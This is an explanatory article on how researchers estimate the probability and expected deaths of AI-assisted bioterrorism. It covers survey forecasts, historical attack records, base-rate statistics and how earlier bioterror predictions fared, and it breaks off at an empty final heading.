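# Quantitative estimates and forecasts of AI-enabled catastrophic biological risk

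## What is being estimated, and in what units

Quantitative estimates of AI-enabled catastrophic biological risk put a probability, and often a death toll, on an epidemic that someone causes with help from artificial intelligence. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) writes that the most common explanation for why terrorists have not started an epidemic is that the work is hard and few try, partly because it is hard. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text, answer questions and, with tools, carry out tasks, could make the work easier by coaching people who lack laboratory training. Governments and AI companies need some idea of how much danger this adds before they can judge which safeguards are worthwhile.

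Published estimates differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported on a panel of 272 AI experts. Those who rated the danger from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks gave it, on average, a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030.

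The larger number is seventy times the smaller, but they estimate different things. One covers a single year and the other covers five. The AI panel defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nonetheless opened by putting the odds at one in five and warning of harm "that could kill millions", and gave the financial and intangible thresholds only further down. Saeri and colleagues are more careful. They point out that their definition was more lenient than those in earlier forecasting tournaments, which used thresholds as high as 800 million deaths and produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

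### The event, its cause and the actor

The same forecasters can give very different probabilities depending on the size of the event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how one panel of AI experts answered two questions in mid-2026 about any kind of harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

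Studies of biological risk use widely different thresholds. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, while the 2025 survey counts those that kill at least 100,000. A "global catastrophe" usually means the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is 8,000 times the survey's threshold. Even extinction needs a definition, and the forecasting tournament that Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* set it at fewer than 5,000 survivors. An existential catastrophe is broader, because it includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction. When Williams compared older estimates with the tournament's, the outcomes included human extinction, existential catastrophe, a population decline of more than 95% and "infinite impact", with end dates from 2100 to 2120.

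Several studies also accept economic damage as an alternative to deaths, but they equate the two at very different rates. Saeri and colleagues pair 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of LLM-generated forecasts, pairs 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that paired 100,000 deaths with $1 trillion, or $10 million per death. An outbreak that killed few people but closed borders and factories would reach the $100 billion threshold long before the $1 trillion one, so treating all of these as forecasts of deaths introduces an error of unknown size.

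An estimate also needs to specify the cause. Parry and colleagues use "human-caused" to cover both accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, and deliberate ones. That category is sensible for public health planners, who have to deal with the epidemic either way, but it is less useful for estimating the risk of terrorism. A forecaster might attribute most of the 0.3% to accidents, and the median would not show it.

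Righetti narrows the estimate further by considering only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and only deliberate attacks with a disease that spreads from person to person. This excludes every government programme. It also excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological agents before it turned to sarin gas, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given capability.

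Righetti's central estimate for such an epidemic, before AI systems reach the capabilities that worry him, is 0.15% a year. His event covers fewer causes and actors than the survey's, but a wider range of sizes. Because neither event contains the other, we can't conclude from these figures that lone attackers make up half of the survey's 0.3%.

### What "AI-enabled" means

An attack is AI-enabled, in the sense that matters for risk, only if AI made a difference that other tools would not have made. If the attacker consulted a chatbot but a search engine or a textbook would have served as well, the epidemic would have happened anyway. Calling an attack AI-enabled is therefore a claim about what would have happened if the same person had no AI, which nobody can observe. Righetti includes this condition in the definition of his scenarios, which require the AI system to play a major counterfactual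 role relative to other tools.

Absolute risk is the total probability of the event in a given scenario, including any contribution from AI. Added risk is the absolute risk with AI minus the risk without it, and relative risk is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. The same result can sound very different depending on which measure is reported. Righetti estimates that if AI systems taught many more science graduates the laboratory skills, and also helped them plan, the annual probability of a lone-actor epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The relative risk is nearly sevenfold, but the added risk is about 0.85 percentage points, and the chance of a year without such an epidemic is still about 99%. If the estimates are right and AI adds attacks but prevents none, about 85% of the epidemics in the scenario with AI would not have occurred without it, although investigators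 could not be certain which ones.

Researchers define "uplift" as the increase in a person's success at a task from having AI rather than only other resources such as the internet. They can measure it in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to groups with and without AI. Uplift at a task doesn't translate directly into added risk, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and the luck to avoid arrest. Forecasters seem to agree. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding at a set of laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. The forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little over double.

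"Baseline" has two meanings here. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it for the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, so subtracting it from the total risk leaves AI's contribution. In the 2025 survey, the baseline of 0.3% is the respondents' forecast for 2028, given whatever AI they expected to exist by then. They raised it to 1.5% assuming that LLMs could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The 1.2-point difference is the effect of learning that AI is better than expected. AI's total contribution could be larger, because the 0.3% may already include some of it.

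Other forecasts replace the counterfactual with a test of whether AI was the "proximate cause", as the LLM dashboard does for its global catastrophes. If a person released a virus after months of coaching from a chatbot, the release might well fail that test, even if it would not have happened without the chatbot.

### From one year to many

Some studies give a probability per year and others a probability by 2050 or 2100. To convert, let *p* be the annual probability. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *p*. If *p* never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one event is

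1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 0.3% a year, the formula gives a probability over 75 years of 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20%. At 1.5% a year, it gives about 68%. Multiplying the rate by the number of years is a fair approximation for the smaller rate (22.5%) but gives an impossible probability for the larger (112.5%). Over five years, the survey's 0.3% a year comes to 1.5%, which reduces the ratio between the AI panel's 21% and the survey's figure from 70 to 14. The different definitions must account for at least part of the remaining gap.

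The 75-year figures, though, are arithmetic extrapolations from the 2025 survey, whose respondents were forecasting for 2028. There are good reasons to doubt that any such rate would hold for decades. Technology may make more people capable of an attack, while vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on synthetic DNA may lower the risk. A first large attack would also change the rate, by provoking a crackdown or inspiring imitators.

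Forecasters let the annual rate change over time. In the 2022 tournament, the most common historical rate among teams that considered natural pathogens was 0.3% to 0.35% a year for a disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. (The resemblance to the survey's 0.3% is a coincidence; 1% of humanity is 80 million people.) Several teams noted that this implied a 20–24% chance by 2100. The final medians were well below that, and Williams takes this as a sign that most forecasters thought medicine and technology had reduced the danger. Forecasters tend to adjust the rate upward for engineered pathogens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's long-run answers into annual rates for two periods. On the experts' answers, the annual probability of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity is 0.18% in a baseline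 period and 0.58% in a "time of perils".

The annual risk implied by the LLM dashboard's forecasts changes over time. In September 2026, its median forecasts of a global catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause were 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These imply an average annual rate of about 0.1% up to 2030, nearly 0.3% from 2031 to 2050, and about half that afterwards. Extending the first year's 0.01% to 2100 at a constant rate would give less than 1%.

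Nobody knows the true annual rate, and putting an average of the possible rates into the formula overstates the long-run risk, even if the true rate is constant. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 3% or zero. Using the average of 1.5% gives a 68% chance of an event within 75 years. The correct figure is 45%, because the chance is 90% if the rate is 3% and zero otherwise.

### Expected deaths

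The probability of passing a death threshold doesn't distinguish an epidemic that just passes it from one that kills a billion people. Expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, so they reflect the difference. If every epidemic in the 2025 survey's category killed exactly 100,000 people, a probability of 0.3% a year would mean 300 expected deaths a year. Righetti uses half that probability but gets 2,000, because he allows for tolls between 100,000 and 10 million once an outbreak takes off.

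The largest outcomes can make up most of the expected total. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated about 720,000 expected deaths a year from natural influenza pandemics, although most years have none. Severe pandemics like that of 1918 account for roughly 95% of that total, and more frequent moderate ones account for the rest. Fan and colleagues write that a severe influenza pandemic might kill 2,500 times as many people as the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak in western Africa, which killed about 11,300. An outbreak like Ebola is much more likely than a severe influenza pandemic in any given year.

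The same thing happens with engineered pandemics, to a greater degree. The table gives the sum in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* for the tournament's experts in the time of perils. The two right-hand columns show annual figures.

| Share of humanity killed | Share assumed in the sum | Probability | Contribution to expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 2% | 0.49% | 0.0098% |
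| 10–100% | 20% | 0.0669% | 0.0134% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.0228% | 0.0228% |
| Total | | 0.58% | 0.0460% |

In a population of 8 billion, 0.046% is about 3.7 million expected deaths a year. Human extinction accounts for 4% of the probability but half of the expected deaths. The superforecasters' answers give 0.0041%, about a tenth as much, and extinction accounts for only a twentieth of that. More than half of the gap between the groups therefore comes from their estimates for human extinction, which has no precedent.

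Past epidemics are of limited help in estimating that row. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied death tolls over 2,500 years and concluded that they are extremely fat-tailed: the chance of exceeding a given toll falls so slowly as the toll increases that the few largest events carry most of the information. In the extreme case, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average toll of past epidemics is a poor guide to the next one. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a distribution with a thinner tail could explain them equally well. The record is too short to show which distribution is right, so an estimate of expected deaths depends heavily on an assumption about the worst cases.

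### Where the numbers come from

Researchers and officials produce these estimates in four ways. They can count past events to get a base rate, which is how often something has happened per year or per attempt. The rate depends on the reference class, the set of events they consider similar enough to count. They can ask experts or superforecasters through a structured procedure called elicitation. They can build a decomposition model by splitting an attack into steps, estimating each one and combining the results. Governments, international bodies and AI companies also issue official judgments, often as a category or a word such as "low" rather than a percentage. An estimate can draw on more than one of these methods. Righetti's model uses both historical cases and answers from the 2025 survey, so agreement between the model and the survey is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent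 results would be.

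## What the record of past attacks can and cannot show

As far as historians know, nobody since the Second World War has deliberately started an epidemic on the scale these forecasts describe. Terrorists and criminals have used biological agents on a smaller scale, and several researchers have collected the cases. The researchers' totals range from 33 to 180. They differ mostly because some researchers count only attacks, while others include plots, threats and hoaxes.

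### The cases

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, searched public sources for every case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. By the 2001 revision he had looked into 269 allegations and confirmed 180 cases that did not involve governments, of which 137 were threats or hoaxes. Carus separates terrorists, who have political, religious or other ideological aims, from criminals. Terrorists account for only 27 of the 180 cases. They obtained an agent in eight and used it, or tried to, in five. Terrorist and criminal attacks together harmed 881 people, ten of whom died, all in criminal attacks.

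Even this small toll is uncertain. One of the five terrorist cases is the Polish resistance's use of biological agents against German forces. A Polish official claimed that it killed 200 Germans, but Carus found no confirmation and left those deaths out. Including them would raise the total from 10 to 210.

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, maintains a database of ideologically motivated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events since 1990. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* describes an earlier version, which includes failed attempts, plots and even "proto-plots" as well as attacks. Righetti cites 581 attempts to obtain a weapon from the database, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. For biological weapons, 26 of 130 attempts (20%) succeeded. Binder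 (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a later version with 593 events. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all of the biological attacks have used toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from person to person.

The Global Terrorism Database, also from Maryland, covers terrorist attacks with any weapon. It is the source of a widely repeated count of 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, which appears in *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review. According to the online encyclopaedia of the Union of International Associations (UIA), those attacks killed 9 people and injured 806.

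Most of those injuries came from one attack. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. They wanted to make residents of a nearby town too ill to vote in an election. Carus reports that about 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people as part of an effort to seize control of Japan. Its members included trained scientists, and it had plenty of money. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but caused no known casualties. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, and *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* puts the number of injured at 5,500.

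In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to targets in the United States, killing five people. The FBI's suspect, anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins, died before a trial could establish a motive. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which only these letters caused any deaths.

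None of these three groups or individuals released an agent that spreads easily from person to person. The record therefore contains almost no attempts at the kind of attack the forecasts cover, so the lack of successes is weak evidence about how often such an attempt would succeed.

Chemical attacks have been far more common than biological ones, making up about 84% of the attacks in Binder's count against 10%. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 chemical incidents, more than ten times the 33 biological attacks in nearly the same period. Judging by past harm, chemical weapons look like the bigger problem. The 284 attacks in Binder's count killed 546 people that we know of, or about two each, but the concern with biological weapons is that a single event could be thousands of times larger than that.

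### Zero events in 80 years

A record with no deliberate epidemics still puts an upper limit on their annual probability. If that probability is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of *p* ≈ 3.7%. A higher rate would make the record quite surprising, but any lower rate, including zero, is compatible with it.

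Getting a single best estimate from the record requires a prior assumption about which annual rates are plausible. Laplace's rule of succession treats every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* events in *n* years, it gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 100%, and gives (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), or about 0.6%. Both calculations use the same data, so the twofold difference comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who strongly believed at the outset that such attacks are nearly impossible would get a much lower estimate from the same 80 years.

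The table gives the chance of 80 quiet years under five different annual rates.

| Annual probability | Chance of no event in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.3% | 79% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 5% |

The record is only about twice as likely under a rate of 0.01% as under a rate of 1%, even though the rates differ by a factor of 100. If we initially considered the two rates equally likely, we should now be about 69% confident in the lower one. It would take around 300 quiet years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. Righetti makes the same point about his own estimates: without a long enough record, we can't easily tell a one-in-100-year event from a one-in-10,000-year event, so choosing between them comes down to judgment.

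The starting date matters too. Counting from 1945 leaves out the Japanese army's use of plague during the Second World War. This may be reasonable for an estimate of the risk from terrorists, but less so for one that includes states.

The calculation changes much more if accidents count, as they do in the 2025 survey's category of human-caused epidemics. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. If exactly one of these pandemics was human-caused, Laplace's rule gives 2.4% a year, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%, and the upper bound rises to 5.8%. If both were, Laplace's rule gives 3.7% and the Jeffreys prior gives 3.1%.

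One event also reverses the comparison between 0.01% and 1%. A record with no events favors the lower rate by about 2 to 1, but a record with one favors the higher rate by more than 45 to 1, because even a single event in 80 years would be very unlikely at 0.01%. A forecaster's opinion about where one pandemic came from can therefore affect this estimate more than everything in the terrorism databases. That opinion has little bearing on the risk of deliberate attacks, though, because a laboratory can leak a virus without anyone intending harm.

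### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Another approach is to study how the death tolls of ordinary terrorist attacks are distributed and extend the pattern to larger ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used it to ask whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Among attacks of that size, the death tolls are fat-tailed, like those of past epidemics, and a power law fits them well. The chance that an attack in this group kills at least *x* people is roughly

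(*x*/10)^−1.4.

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. The formula gives each attack a chance of about 0.038% of killing at least 2,749 people, the death toll in New York. Over 994 attacks, that gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size and a chance of about 32% of at least one in the 40 years. Clauset and Woodard's full method, which refits the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data, gives 30% or 35%, depending on whether they fix the ten-death cut-off or estimate it. Two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 19% and 11%. By any of these estimates, an attack as large as that of 2001 was not an outlier.

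Extending the same formula to epidemics gives an estimate that deserves little trust. Under the formula, an attack that kills ten or more people has a 1 in 400,000 chance of killing 100,000. At the historical average of about 25 such attacks a year, we would expect one that kills 100,000 every 16,000 years, or a 0.006% chance a year. Clauset and Woodard don't make this calculation, which goes 36 times beyond the largest attack in their data. The three curves give broadly similar answers for an attack like that of 2001, but they diverge for larger ones. Critics of Cirillo and Taleb found the same difficulty in the history of epidemics. The calculation also assumes that epidemics would follow the same pattern as bombings and shootings. A contagious disease can go on spreading for years, whereas a bomb does all its damage at once, so the largest biological attacks may be much more common, relative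 to small ones, than the formula implies. But far fewer people can make a virus than a bomb, which makes biological attacks less likely.

Clauset and Woodard separated the attacks by weapon. They estimated a 2.3% chance of at least one chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%. For explosives, the estimate was 37%. They write that large chemical and biological attacks are possible, but that attacks with these weapons have been rare at every size. They urge "strong caution" about reading these figures as forecasts.

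Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 show why. With about 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, the chance of another attack as large as that of 2001 was 4–12%. With 2,000 a year, roughly the level of 2007, it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. The number of attacks affected the forecast more than the choice of curve did, and no curve can predict that number. The method also assumes that attacks are independent, that the pattern of death tolls stays the same and that governments go on preventing attacks about as well as before. Paddock (2013), introducing the paper and its published discussion in *Editorial*, notes that the discussants questioned both the treatment of extreme events and the assumption of independence.

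### Missing plots, waves and new technology

START's researchers work only from public sources, so they miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotter abandoned privately, and there could be many of these. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving the toxin ricin, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed believed strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, over thirty times the rate of public incidents. Nobody can check this from public records. Even an attack that makes hundreds of people ill can take a long time to enter the literature. According to Carus, the first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared 13 years after it happened.

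If the record is missing failed plots, the count of deliberate epidemics is still zero, but each attempt must be less likely to succeed than we thought. For example, if the Maryland database omits one failed biological attempt for every failed attempt it includes, the share of attempts in which someone obtained an agent would fall from 20% to 11%. An AI system that made up for missing skills would be more dangerous if many people try and fail than if hardly anyone tries. Righetti's model needs an attempt rate for this reason, and he describes it as an especially difficult number to interpret.

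The public record is also uneven. The United States accounts for 21% of the events in the Maryland database, and Binder suspects that the large share of individual perpetrators there is due more to open courts than to a greater number of attackers. Chinese authorities reported 24 events in 35 years, 22 of which a single group carried out in 1998. The database leaves out attacks that are clearly criminal, such as four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012. START has begun a separate database for crimes, which so far includes 71 events and at least 64 deaths. The distinction is awkward for forecasters, since an epidemic started without an ideological motive would be just as deadly.

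Trends are hard to identify for similar reasons. Carus at first found that only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s. After more research, he found that 19 of 27 did, and concluded that interest in biological agents was growing. Binder, with another two decades of data, finds that CBRN events of all kinds have generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017.

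Attacks came in waves during that decline. Binder identifies three main surges, by Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. Righetti suggests that news coverage or a prominent attack could inspire imitators, as some studies have found for suicides and mass shootings. However, COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. If attempts cluster like this, 80 quiet years provide less information than 80 independent trials would. Only a handful of groups may have had the motive and the means in that time, and the next such group could be different.

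The main difficulty in using past attacks to estimate AI-enabled risk is that they took place when biological work was harder. In Carus's survey, everyone who made a victim ill had some scientific or medical training, and there was no evidence that any perpetrator had grown a virus. Binder likewise finds that ideological attackers generally lack biological skills. The need for such skills helps explain the low toll so far, but AI might lower that barrier. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been as accessible then as it is now.

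One response is to use only recent years, when the technology was closer to today's. With no events in 25 years, Laplace's rule gives 3.7% a year, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%, and the upper bound is 11%. All three are about three times the 80-year figures. The increase comes from using fewer years of data, and would appear even if the technology had not changed.

### Misuse reports from AI companies

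AI companies can observe some people at an earlier stage than any terrorism database records. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed five cases in September 2026 of users who hid which country they were in while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Without the company's monitoring, requests like these would probably never have reached a newspaper or a court.

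The five requests do not count as attempted attacks, because a request is several steps short of obtaining an agent. Most of the biological plots in the Maryland database never obtained one. The requests may also have had an innocent purpose. Kaelber describes a biotechnology company that redesigned the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain to treat disease. Users who hide their country might have bad intentions, or might just be getting around limits on where a company offers its service.

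We also cannot turn the five cases into an annual rate, because they come from one company and include only the users it noticed. People who run an openly available model on their own computers do not appear in any company's logs. If the number of reported cases rises next year, the reason could be more malicious users, more users of every kind or better detection. Adding these cases to the older databases would create an apparent surge in 2026, because nobody kept comparable records of what would-be attackers looked up in the 1990s.

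## Earlier predictions of catastrophic bioterrorism and what happened

Experts and officials estimated the probability of bioterrorism long before language models existed, and some of their forecasts can now be checked because the deadlines have passed.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported their estimates for four kinds of attack anywhere in the world. The biological question was about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the chemical question used nearly the same words. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion, and the radiological question covered a "dirty bomb"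 affecting a major portion of a city.

| Type of attack | Five years: median (average) | Ten years: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10% (19.7%) | 20% (32.6%) |
| Chemical | 15% (20.1%) | 15% (30.5%) |
| Nuclear | 10% (16.4%) | 20% (29.2%) |
| Radiological | 25% (27.1%) | 40% (39.8%) |

Both biological medians work out at about 2% a year. The averages are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year biological question, four put the chance at 97% or more, and three put it below 4%. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also found that about 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, against roughly 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. This cluster is suspicious because people often say "50%" when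 they mean that they have no idea.

Lugar also estimated the combined risk of any attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), though his questionnaire had no question about it. He put the risk at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He warned that simply compounding the four risks would not give this estimate, since they are not independent, but he didn't explain how he got it, and Booker and colleagues could not reconstruct it. Compounding the medians as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, so his figures may be rounded results of that calculation.

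Booker and colleagues write that none of these attacks has occurred since 2005. This is clearly true of biological weapons. Whether it is true of chemical weapons depends on what "numerous" means, because al-Qaeda in Iraq put chlorine in truck bombs in 2007 and dozens of people died, though mostly from the explosions.

### The Graham–Talent forecast

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent predicted that unless "the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (quoted in Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*).

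The forecast covered every kind of WMD, but some of the press narrowed it to bioterrorism, as in Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says*. According to Discover, the commission accepted that terrorists still lacked the skill to turn pathogens into weapons, but warned that they could easily acquire it by finding scientists willing to share or sell their knowledge.

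No terrorist caused mass casualties with such a weapon by the deadline. It is less clear whether the forecast failed as written, because it required only that someone use a weapon of mass destruction. Two events in 2013 might meet that condition, though readers of the commission's 2008 warning would not have had either in mind. Letters containing ricin were mailed to President Obama, and US prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, a pressure-cooker bomb.

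### The Rees–Pinker bet

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment as well as those who died. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a $400 stake for charity. Neither man stated a probability, and the stake is too small to show what odds either would have accepted.

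The two set out their reasons in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Pinker argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific event that has never happened before. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. Rees replied that rare extreme events account for most of the risk, so a long run of good years can create false confidence.

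COVID-19 easily passed the threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence. They later adopted the criterion in Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), a question on a public forecasting website. Rees would win if at least two agencies from a list of 11 stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Fewer than two did, so Pinker won.

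Shortly before the deadline, Ridley (2024) argued in *Wuhan wager* that Pinker was about to win a bet that Rees deserved to win. He wrote that most of the agencies had never taken a position and that bureaucratic inertia would keep it that way. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought a leak more likely than not. Both men therefore thought that Rees's prediction had probably come true. Pinker (2024) acknowledged in *Betting men* that winning did not resolve the scientific question. Members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the subject, however, write in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

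### The Metaculus questions

Righetti's list of earlier forecasts includes a 2016 Metaculus question on "a significant bioterror attack by 2020". No such attack took place. On other questions in the same *Pandemic series* (2016), Metaculus users gave a 32% chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020, a 29% chance that a terrorist group would reportedly obtain a viable bioweapon sample, a 15% chance of a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States, and a 5% chance of an attack on crops or livestock.

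All four questions resolved "No". The probabilities add up to 0.8 expected events, and if the questions were independent there was a 39% chance that none would happen, so this result alone is weak evidence against the forecasts. The relative probabilities are more worrying. Stealing a vial is much easier than engineering a virus and attacking people with it, yet forecasters thought the theft half as likely. The theft question covered only the United States, but that hardly seems enough to explain the difference.

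In *Pandemic series*, Anthony asked a longer-range question about "a devastating bioterror attack by 2025". The median forecast from 131 people was 15%, and that deadline has also passed without an attack.

### How much a non-event should change our minds

A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for Lugar's five-year estimates to be valid. This is a common mistake, because a forecaster who gives an attack a 10% chance within five years also gives a 90% chance that none will happen.

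Non-events still carry some information, and a likelihood ratio measures how much. Suppose that one forecaster gave an event probability *a* and another gave it a lower probability *b*. If the event doesn't happen, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of

(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).

Five years without the predicted event are about twice as likely under a 2% forecast for that period as under a 50% forecast (0.98/0.50). Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now be 66% confident in the lower one.

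It takes many more years without an event to tell small annual probabilities apart, as with the 80-year record. The chance of ten years without an event is 97.0% if the annual probability is 0.3% and 86.0% if it is 1.5%. The ratio is 1.13, so ten such years would move someone who considered the two probabilities equally likely to about 53–47 in favor of the lower one.

The next table compares the expired forecasts with an imaginary rival who gave each of the same events a probability of 0.3% a year.

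| Forecast | Probability | Factor in the rival's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar, biological, five years (median) | 10% | 1.09 |
| Lugar, biological, ten years (median) | 20% | 1.21 |
| Metaculus, devastating attack by 2025 | 15% | 1.15 |
| Metaculus, engineered virus by 2020 | 32% | 1.46 |
| Graham–Talent, any WMD by end of 2013 | over 50% | about 2 or more |
| Lugar, biological, ten years (the most alarmed respondents) | 97% | 32 |

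The factors can't be multiplied because the periods overlap, and the same years without an attack would be counted several times. Those years seriously damage the credibility only of forecasters who were nearly certain an attack would happen, and the typical Lugar respondent loses very little credibility.

Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, describing their predictive ability as poor. They treat the experts' average five-year estimates as rates and find, for each weapon, roughly a 50% chance of three five-year periods without an attack, which they call no better than flipping a coin. But that 50% is the chance of seeing this record if the experts were right, so the record is only mild evidence against them. They also count an estimate as correct only if it was 0%, although the absence of an attack doesn't make an estimate of 2% wrong.

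The case against the survey is stronger if we take the four weapons together. If the risks were independent, the ten-year averages implied only a 20% chance that none of the attacks would happen, and the medians implied 33%. If the risks tended to rise and fall together, both figures would be higher. Even using the averages, then, a decade with none of the attacks was at most five times as likely under a forecast that all four were nearly impossible as it was under the survey.

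### Replies on behalf of the forecasters

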